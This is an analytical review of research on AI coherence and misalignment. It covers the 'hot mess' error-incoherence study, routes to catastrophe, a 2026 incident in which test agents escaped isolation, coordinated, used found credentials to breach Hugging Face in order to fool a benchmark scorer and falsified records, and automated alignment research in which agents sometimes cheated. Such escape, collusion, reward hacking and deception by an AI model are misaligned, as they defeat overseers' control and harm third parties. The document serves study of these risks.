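### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's work. Hägele and colleagues found this for every model and every kind of task when they sorted the questions by the average amount of reasoning each prompted. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the agent took. In their blog post, they call this their most robust finding.

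Difficulty could explain some of the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence, since models reason longer about harder questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one.

Developers can also make a model reason for longer by raising its reasoning budget. Doing so improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning doesn't seem harmful in itself. When a model spontaneously reasons for much longer than it usually does on a question, the extra length may be a symptom of reasoning that has already gone wrong.

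*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that answers may vary more across longer attempts because of the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short argument may be able to make only one or two answers plausible, while a long one can do so for several. Longer attempts would then vary more even if every model reasoned equally steadily. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

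The objection undermines the claim that long reasoning causes incoherence. It is a weaker objection to a forecast about how systems will fail, because long real-world projects also give an agent more plausible ways to go wrong. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought the whole finding was trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and that nobody had reason to expect a model to pursue a wrong goal more consistently just because the task was harder.

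### Larger models, mixed results

Model size matters more than reasoning length for the order of T_d and T_c, but the evidence on size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by how much reasoning they needed. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Squared bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

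Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. The length of a model's reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than the model's size did.

An early abstract of the paper emphasized that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this was technically true but selective. Gemma 3's error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size in four of the five groups of questions, and he thought some of the other upward slopes looked like noise. The data support the more modest conclusion that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors more consistent. The models were also fairly small, and Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025. Systems released in 2026 can do much longer and harder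 work, so they might behave differently.

Hägele and colleagues then built a test in which they controlled the goal. They wrote a simple program that moves towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl, whose sides are much steeper in some directions than in others. They trained small neural networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate the program's steps. Each network then had to take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to stay on course over a long sequence.

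Each network always took its most likely step, so variance in this experiment measures how widely the end points scatter across different starts. RobertM objected that the small networks lacked ability and were not misaligned in any sense, since they had no tendency to aim at something else. A commenter replied that the result was still some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimizers. The experiment does show that aim can improve before steadiness does. But its training data contained only the right target, so it cannot show what a model would learn first if its training rewarded the wrong one.

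Averaging a model's answers is an easy way to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number combined while bias stayed the same. If the better model in the earlier example averaged nine attempts, its variance would fall from 0.009 to 0.001. Its squared bias would still be 0.001, so its error-incoherence would drop from 90% to 50%.

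Hägele and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for actions an agent can't take back. An agent could still compare several drafts of a plan before acting on one. A company could therefore build a fairly consistent system around an inconsistent model, and the system might reach T_c, in this narrow sense, well before the model did.

### What the measure can reveal about wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Their reasoning was partly theoretical. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule. Very few such systems optimize a fixed goal, so training one to do so should take considerable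 effort. Random errors also accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them.

RobertM quoted a reply from Claude Opus 4.5 to the point about rarity. According to the reply, systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare among all possible dynamical systems, yet training finds them; what matters is which systems training favours, and companies are working hard to train systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods.

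His larger complaint was that a ratio is a poor measure of danger. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose errors are almost entirely incoherent. That doesn't show it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. Another commenter pointed out that variation can be the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses unpredictably, and anyone who scored each move against a fixed answer would mistake that skill for noise.

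The discussion also returned to Soares's claim that a system's capabilities will generalize further than its good behaviour. One commenter argued that the bias-variance test does bear on this claim. A skilled planner with the wrong goal would generally choose whatever served that goal best, so its failures should look alike. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin in a platform game learned to keep running to the right instead. Mostly random failures in advanced systems would therefore be evidence that their capabilities had not generalized further than their good behaviour. RobertM answered that a deceptive system would look friendly, and its errors would look incoherent, for as long as people were measuring it.

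The commenter seems right about systems that don't hide their goals. But the tests in this study have answer keys, and a deceptive system would have every reason to answer science questions correctly. Its only errors would be honest mistakes, so counting them would show how good it is at science but nothing about what it would do with more freedom.

One author replied to RobertM that they had studied only consistency between separate attempts, not how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt tend to go in the same direction. The author also agreed that some of the writing, especially in the blog post, had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

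Hägele and colleagues then changed their wording. Their conference abstract had stated that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. In the later version, they wrote that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they renamed the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, they describe the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent and acknowledge that their method can reveal little about hidden objectives or open-ended goals. They still predict occasional industrial accidents and less consistent pursuit of misaligned goals in the later abstract.

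Hägele and colleagues made an exception to that prediction. A model's bias includes the gap between what it does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. They believed the second gap was negligible in their tasks, because a correct answer or a working program was exactly what they wanted. Where it isn't negligible, greater capability shrinks the variance and the first gap but leaves the second in place.

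A small calculation shows how this could reverse the trend. Suppose that rewarding slightly the wrong thing adds a fixed 0.002 to a system's squared bias, that its other bias is negligible, and that its variance starts at 0.009. Error-incoherence is then 82%. If variance falls to a tenth, to 0.0009, error-incoherence falls to 31%, and another tenfold drop in variance brings it to 4%. The system's errors would be mostly inconsistent at first, but it would end up making the same mistake nearly every time. This is why Hägele and colleagues recommended more research on badly specified training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in ways its developers did not intend.

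### Whether long tasks already require coherence

Several critics thought the success of AI agents had already settled the question. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* found it ridiculous to suggest that agents grow less coherent as they become more capable, when the industry is racing to raise its scores on a benchmark that rewards staying coherent for longer. The benchmark comes from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities.

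In 2023, a commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* expected this trend, for reasons much like Grace's. The commenter thought less coherent systems would struggle to win customers, and perhaps even to get through training.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Models have therefore become much more coherent in absolute terms as they became more capable. By that standard, Sohl-Dickstein's warning sign has been visible for several years.

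This is compatible with the findings on error-incoherence. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal slip in every minute of work. A model that succeeds half the time on 3.5-minute tasks would have about an 18% chance of a fatal slip each minute, and one that succeeds half the time on 214-minute tasks would have about a 0.3% chance. The second model can finish much longer tasks because it slips far less often, but its remaining slips are as random as the first model's.

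On the same assumption, a model that succeeds 50% of the time on 214-minute tasks would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 33 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 3 minutes. A model can therefore have a long time horizon at a 50% success rate and still be quite unreliable, which matters for any plan that has to work the first time.

Two quite different models can also have the same METR time horizon. One might complete every task of a given length on half of its attempts, while the other always completes half of the tasks of that length and never completes the rest. With pass/fail scoring, the first has an error-incoherence of 50% and the second has 0%. Running the bias-variance calculation on many attempts at each of METR's tasks would distinguish them.

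The measurements are least certain for the most capable models. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is little more than a lower bound. A correction in March 2026 reduced the estimates for some recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the growth since 2023.

Someone at METR also chooses the goal of every task. A model could complete all the tasks and still adopt whatever goal the next user gave it. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that models can follow a plan for hours, but much weaker evidence that a model has goals of its own that would last from one task to the next.

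## 2026: real incidents, and which catastrophes need a coherent system

Whether a model that can follow a plan for hours is coherent enough to cause a catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would happen. A system has to keep the same aims the whole time if it is hiding them until it is strong enough to act on them, but it could bring down a power grid by mistake without having any aims.

Most thinking about this has been hypothetical, but in July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 of the agents' records, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked, so we can compare the theory with a real case.

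### What has to stay fixed, and for how long

| Route to catastrophe | What has to stay consistent | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed disloyalty | One hidden aim | Until the system can act on it, perhaps years |
| Open pursuit of power | An aim that outlasts single tasks and setbacks | Probably months or years |
| Misuse | The human user's aim | The system needs to last only one task at a time |
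| Accident in a critical system | Nothing | One action can be enough |
| Many agents acting together | A rough common purpose | Possibly days |
| Gradual loss of human influence | The incentives of companies and governments | Decades, but no AI system needs a goal that lasts so long |

Concealed disloyalty requires the most coherence. The system has to end up with an aim its developers didn't intend, work out that revealing it would lead to retraining, and behave well until it can act on that aim. It has to keep the same aim throughout, because if the aim changes, the waiting won't have helped it achieve the new one.

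If a system has a 99% chance of keeping to its hidden aim on any given day, independently of other days, it has a 96% chance (0.99⁴) of lasting four days but less than a 3% chance (0.99³⁶⁵) of lasting a year. Sharing the secret among many copies makes it harder to keep, since one copy's confession could expose them all. But this calculation understates the risk if the system arrives at the same aim again whenever it thinks about its situation. It could then lapse one day and return to the aim the next, and people might not notice the lapse.

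A system that pursues power openly has less to hide, but it still has to persist through long projects. In 2022, Grace published a list of gaps in the argument for AI catastrophe, and several concern this route. A system can tend to bring about an outcome without seizing every opportunity. It might plan shrewdly to raise a supermarket's profits and never consider manipulating its customers' brains, because that isn't the kind of behaviour it learned. Its goals may also be too short-term. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources to play better chess.

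Taking power also takes a lot of effort and resources. Grace wrote that she would like some good romance and that controlling the universe would presumably help, but that this is a laughable way to pursue almost any human goal. An AI system might find taking power much easier than she would. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether it would be easy enough to be the system's best plan.

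Dario Amodei's objection that AI models may not pursue one narrow goal applies mainly to these two routes. It has little bearing on misuse, where a person supplies the goal and keeps it steady. If a system completes some harmful step only half the time, and the user can tell when it has worked, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Inconsistency can even help the user. A model that refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, at random, has a 65% chance of agreeing at least once in ten attempts.

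Accidents can happen without anyone pursuing a goal. Suppose 10,000 copies of a system each take 100 actions a day in hospitals, factories and power stations, and one action in a million does serious harm. There will be one serious accident a day on average. Random errors are fairly easy to guard against. If two systems check every dangerous action and each misses a fault 1% of the time, both will miss it once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent, but once in 100 times if they have the same blind spot. Error-incoherence therefore gives some protection against this kind of disaster.

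A group of agents can pursue an aim for longer than any one member can, because an agent that is about to stop can pass its notes to another. The group may also cause harm that no member planned, for example if thousands of trading programs react to each other's sales.

Gradual loss of human influence is probably the catastrophe that requires the least coherence from AI systems. A bank might let a system approve loans because it is slightly cheaper than the staff, and the bank's competitors might have to follow. Competition would keep pushing companies in this direction without any system doing more than its own job. After enough decisions like this in enough industries, people might no longer know how to take the work back.

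Grace tested the usual argument for AI catastrophe by applying it to corporations. They can do far more than any individual, and they pursue goals that don't match humanity's, yet people don't generally consider them a threat to human survival. Readers replied that corporations consist of people, who have conflicting interests and can refuse orders or reveal secrets, while copies of one AI system would coordinate far better. That reply depends on the copies being coherent as a group, so it supports fears of a takeover more than fears of gradual loss. A company that replaces its employees with AI systems removes the people who could refuse, whether or not those systems share a goal.

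### Capability multiplied by coherence

A system with low coherence can still be powerful. In Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula, effective capability is total capability times the fraction that a system applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold, effective capability falls only if the coherent fraction shrinks more than tenfold. His survey cannot show whether that happens, because the raters ranked the entities without estimating how far apart they were.

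Kokotajlo replied that the classic arguments about AI risk still hold if one replaces "intelligence" with this product throughout. On this view, a system with a low coherent fraction can be dangerous if its total capability is high enough to compensate.

Low coherence would then delay T_d without preventing it. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at an effective capability of 30. At 80% coherence it needs 37.5 units of total capability, and at 30% coherence it needs 100. If capability doubles every six months, the less coherent system becomes dangerous about eight and a half months after the more coherent one. It will still be only 30% coherent at that point, so T_d comes before T_c.

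The product also leaves out misapplied capability, which can do damage even though it contributes nothing to a plan. If a system grows from 10 units of capability at 80% coherence to 100 units at 30%, the amount it misapplies rises from 2 units to 70.

Another commenter made a similar point with a parody in which an amoeba reasons that humans are too inconsistent to threaten amoebas. But people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without thinking about them. Humans have also displaced many larger species, often as a side effect of farming or building. The commenter asked how fast incoherence would have to grow to cancel the growth in power, and how anyone could measure this.

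The comparison with other species has a weakness, however, because humans gained this power collectively. Grace pointed out that a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. Most of the difference comes from shared and accumulated discoveries and from better coordination. She concluded that we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

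Her argument is somewhat reassuring about a single system working alone, but much less so about many systems that can share what they learn.

### How the agents found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw.

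OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of those that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages in a store of software packages that the other agents also used, and it posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

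The agents soon divided projects among themselves, appointed owners, and set up mailboxes and rules for asking others to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they introduced cryptographic signatures, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

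This is close to what Grace thought an AI would need to compete with human society. She had also suggested that people might limit AI systems by denying them access and trust. The agents got access anyway, using credentials they found exposed on the internet.

### What they were after

Early reports described the attack as a search for answers to the benchmark. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the agents had looked for them in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that most of the agents had a different main goal.

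According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, the agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours, so they could already produce the correct answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work. They expected it to reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped Hugging Face's private data would contain clues.

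METR used an AI model to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many agents had several motives. By the model's count, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 showed an interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, 44 were exploring opportunistically, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60. METR had little time to check the classifications, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

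OpenAI wasn't using the kind of scorer the agents feared. METR believes the agents could have submitted their reverse-engineered flags and received full marks. The days of work they spent trying to get past such a scorer, including an attack on another company, were unnecessary.

The agents pursued a common aim with great persistence, unlike a machine that fails at random, but a false belief made almost all of their effort pointless. This combination doesn't fit neatly into either of the usual pictures. A system can be coherent in what it pursues and badly wrong about how to get it, and it can still harm people along the way.

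The agents also spent a good deal of effort falsifying their own records. At least 96 of the records METR examined contained false entries, all of them small and easily noticed tests. The agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, which suggests that the false entries were not the beginning of concealed disloyalty. Greenblatt reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that a representative example of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

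That finding is weaker than it looks. METR had only six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied. METR might also have missed subtle falsification. But the agents discussed their cheating openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read, which would be odd if they had been hiding a long-term plan from people.

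### How long they kept to it

The main attack on Hugging Face took less than a day. An agent found working credentials on 10 July and made a breakthrough early the next morning. Hundreds of other agents then quickly dropped their own projects to help, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand. By the afternoon, the agents were spreading through the company's systems.

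At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The length of the attack is therefore only a minimum for how long the agents could keep going, and they might have continued for much longer.

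The wider effort to fool the scorer had begun on 8 July and continued after individual agents were lost. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became a leading organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this organiser.

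The notes also passed on a mistaken warning that the scorer would be strict about how an agent had obtained its flag, and the newcomer organised hundreds of agents around it. Menon and colleagues had found that agents can inherit goal drift from a weaker agent's record. Here, the group's aim stayed stable while a false belief spread, so written notes can make a group more persistent without making it better informed.

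There is also evidence that agents behaved consistently without any contact with each other. OpenAI's technical report dates the first unauthorised communication between agents to May. Early in July their activity caused an outage, and on 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased their messages. New tests began the next day. Within about 20 hours of the first agents starting, some were communicating again, and a few hours later another agent founded the main message board without knowing that the others were communicating.

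The new agents had no old messages to read, so they could not have been following instructions from earlier ones. They were similar models in similar situations, and they behaved similarly. Such a tendency can last for months even if no agent keeps a plan for more than a few days. It may be nearly as troublesome for a developer as a lasting goal, because deleting the agents and their notes does not remove it.

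### A lasting goal, or one that lasts as long as the task

The attack can be read as showing that harm on this scale requires no lasting goal. OpenAI said that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune that the agent he had studied was mapping what it could do and wasn't trying to break things. Many agents joined an existing project with little reasoning about whether it would help with their own task.

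The group was also inconsistent in many expected ways. Agents overwrote each other's work and made confident predictions that turned out wrong. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another set out to search Hugging Face's systems, hoping they were connected to the practice programs, though METR could find no good reason for this.

The agents were also inconsistent about what they considered wrong. Many noted that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. The group considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but dropped the plan because of ethical objections. An agent that cared only about its score would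 have had little reason to hold back in these ways.

The other reading is that the agents' goals were coherent for the length of a task, and that they needed nothing more. They kept pursuing the same end by different means, which was Yudkowsky's test for telling an agent with a goal from a blender that happens to blend apples. When they could not solve their tasks, they looked for answers. Once they had answers, they tried to deceive the scorer, and when they didn't know enough about the scorer, they broke into another company to look for that information.

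Some of the agents weighed risks and benefits much as decision theory recommends. One had planned to end its run with an experiment on the scoring process. It estimated that the experiment could help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have over a 20% chance of spoiling its result, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

Other agents gave up their chances for the group. Recruiters urged agents to run experiments that could end those agents' work. They looked for agents that were nearly out of budget, or that had already seen a forbidden answer and expected to fail. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned, “Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational.” Another promised to help, tried to delay by two hours, then decided that fairness required it to keep its word.

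These sacrifices make it hard to say exactly what the agents wanted. An agent that is certain to fail neither loses nor gains by helping others, so its own score cannot explain why it helps. The agents may have cared about the group's success or followed a habit of cooperating. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not have permission to investigate whether that training caused the sacrifices.

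The second reading fits the attack better. Random failures would have scattered in different directions, whereas nearly all the agents METR studied in the busiest hour were interested in the scorer. But the coherence was limited to one type of task for a few days, and agents with mixed motives achieved it partly by copying and instructing one another. METR's findings don't show a goal that would have outlasted the tests.

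They do not rule one out either. Some agents sought general capabilities for the group, and on 13 July agents obtained administrator credentials for OpenAI's software store. METR did not learn what the agents did with those credentials. OpenAI has reported that agents compromised more of its infrastructure over the following days, but those days fell outside the period METR had agreed to study. Such access would be useful both to an agent trying only to pass a test and to one seeking lasting influence, so the agents' attempts to get it cannot show which kind they were.

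Among the routes to catastrophe, the attack most resembles many agents acting together. It was far from a catastrophe and does not show that any model had reached T_d, but it weakens the idea that serious harm can't happen until AI systems have stable long-term goals. If similar agents had been able to do much more damage, the same few days of common purpose could have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

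It also counts against Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance that incoherence would be obvious at every stage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, somebody still has to notice obvious misbehaviour and stop it.

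Other companies have had related problems. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. These incidents make it less likely that a quirk of one model caused the July attack, but they don't show how often agents misbehave or how long their aims last.

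One way to distinguish the two readings would be to give the same model a task it could pass, tell it that it had passed, and see whether it kept seeking access. METR could not run experiments on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. That decision fits another of Grace's arguments, that developers have a reason to avoid systems that pursue their goals too forcefully if such systems are hard to control. OpenAI called the model "highly persistent", but persistence also makes an agent useful for long projects.

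## 2026: AI systems doing alignment research, and whether early ones can help align later ones

The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided a hard project among themselves and worked on it for days. Agents with that ability could also work on safety. If AI systems become useful before they become coherent, people could have early systems do alignment research while those systems are still too inconsistent to pursue aims of their own. By the time capable and coherent systems arrived, their developers would already know how to give them the right goals.

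This hope requires useful capability to arrive before T_c. It doesn't require T_d to come before T_c, since a system might do good research without being able to cause a catastrophe. The early systems must be skilled enough to find what people would not have found in time, people must be able to tell their good results from their bad ones, and the work must finish before late systems arrive. Greater skill makes the last two conditions harder to meet, because a more skilled system produces work that is harder to check, and its developers can use it to build its successor sooner.

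*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain. Copies of Agent N work with people to align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the risk looks low enough, Agent N+1 then helps assess Agent N+2. If each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 60%.

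The chain also needs a first agent that people can trust. An agent too incoherent to keep a hidden aim throughout a research programme might qualify, because it couldn't steer the programme towards that aim. The July attack weakens this argument somewhat, since new agents with no memory of the earlier ones fell into the same behaviour within a day.

### Ngo, Yudkowsky and the forgetful scientist

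Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this plan in written conversations in 2021. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to do most of the alignment work eventually. He was willing to suppose that, beyond some level of intelligence, a system would need general methods of planning that led it to pursue goals in the real world. But he thought that level might be well above human intelligence. In that case, people could build systems that helped solve alignment before they built any that would decide to take over.

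He described an agent trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the data, but after a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. In the terms used here, this is an early system whose lack of goal stability makes it safer.

Yudkowsky replied that alignment research was one of the worst jobs to give such a system. It would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail, and he thought both more dangerous than designing nanotechnology. He allowed that a program with an enormous store of shallow patterns might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without thinking about the outside world. He would have switched to that line of research at once if proving a theorem could save the world, but he knew of no such theorem. Science, he argued,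 requires hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is a form of planning. He thought a system that learned to plan in one area would be very close to one that could plan in others, just as a system that learns to drive red cars is very close to one that can drive blue cars.

In a later exchange, he compared asking for a safely weak system that does world-saving work to asking for water that isn't wet.

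They also disagreed about how much time there would be. Yudkowsky expected AI to spend less than five years at a roughly human level before someone could scale it up far enough to destroy the world. Soares, who moderated, thought much depended on whether people would have a fairly long period to study less dangerous systems and learn to align them. Rohin Shah, who joined later, expected AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb towards real planning, and he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. A gradual change would leave more time to use the intermediate systems.

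Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if "alignment research" means solving the whole problem. It is weaker if a system does only a small part of the work, and AI agents have since run many alignment experiments without trying to take over. The dispute therefore depends on how much of the problem people can break into small parts.

### Experiments and arguments

In 2025, Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* called automating alignment research the most important use of AI labour for safety. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also published that year, he set out the ways it could fail but still concluded that “we have a real shot”. His milestone was an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts. He thought empirical work would be easier to automate safely than conceptual work, because people can evaluate it more easily, and that progress on experiments could then help with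 the conceptual questions.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that by late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret the inner workings of other models and to monitor their written reasoning. Both tasks are mostly empirical.

The conceptual questions may be harder to hand over. The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor gives the example of Alice, who wants good food in her own stomach. A helper has to translate that into a wish about Alice's stomach, and an AI's concepts may be quite different from hers. Taylor thinks nobody has worked out how such translations should work in general. One reader suggested building philosophically competent assistants to help. The reader saw more than a 10% chance that AI systems would simply turn out to be good at philosophy, but thought it risky to depend on this.

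Taylor expected such tools to be helpful on the whole. She thought systems trained on human work would do better on problems that need faster thinking and fewer random errors than on problems that need something like a bigger brain. She also doubted that philosophers are always trying to solve problems, so their work is an uncertain model for a machine to learn from.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think the difficulty extends to empirical research. Even when an experiment has a clear result, somebody has to judge what it implies about a more capable system in a situation nobody can safely test. Human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until later experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to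 correct themselves, because a mistaken judgement could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

### What a vote among inconsistent helpers can fix

Inconsistency need not ruin a helper's work. Suppose five copies of a model each judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are:

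10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The vote is therefore wrong about 5.8% of the time, or about 0.4% with fifteen copies. In the study by Hägele and colleagues, averaging a model's answers reduced variance for the same reason.

But voting can't correct an error that all the copies share. Suppose each copy is still wrong 20% of the time, but on 5% of the experiments they are all wrong together. Five copies now give a wrong majority about 7.9% of the time and fifteen about 5.1%. However many copies vote, the rate never falls below 5%. Requiring a unanimous vote wouldn't catch the shared errors either, and five independent checkers would all approve a sound experiment only 33% of the time.

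Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems doing alignment research to make many of the same errors because they share weights, training data and training methods. Ten papers might each seem to show that the next agent is safe but all rely on the same mistaken theory of how agents behave. Counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence would make someone far too confident.

Some of the errors would also be strange. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Training makes other errors harder to find. If people reward research that looks right to them, most of the remaining mistakes will be ones that people miss.

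None of this requires an agent with a hidden aim. Random inconsistency also has some value to a supervisor, because disagreement between copies is a warning of possible mistakes. If training removes the disagreement faster than it removes the mistakes, a vote among the copies will look more decisive but give the supervisor less information.

### Ten failures with a score

The largest test so far gave the agents problems that other programs could score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to repair ten chosen failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking, flattering agreement with the user, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

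For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. It could then train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests. The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the model had closed, so a rise from 60% to 70% counted as a quarter. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which drops to zero if any test shows no improvement. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

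The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also improved the models' results on a test the agents never saw, and the gains held when Chen and colleagues applied methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better on almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the comparison favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method but could not test and revise it, while an agent's winning method was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The fairer conclusion is that agents can search through many plausible methods cheaply,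 since an agent cost about $4 an hour and the people earned $150.

The agents in this experiment resemble Ngo's forgetful scientist in that they start each attempt in a new session. But each agent can read a memory file of what it has already tried and a shared forum where the others post what they have found. In a single trial on one failure, removing the forum reduced the improvement from about 23% to 17%. Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that limiting a system's attention would not work if information about the past leaked through. The researchers supplied that information on purpose, because it made the agents more useful. A developer who wants research that lasts for weeks has a reason to remove the forgetfulness that Ngo hoped would keep such agents safe.

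Chen and colleagues also found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. Others copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved methods. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the model that confirmed suspected cheating, so any cheating it couldn't recognize would not have been counted.

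Another experiment comes closer to the chain from Agent N to Agent N+1. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the full programme, scored 72%.

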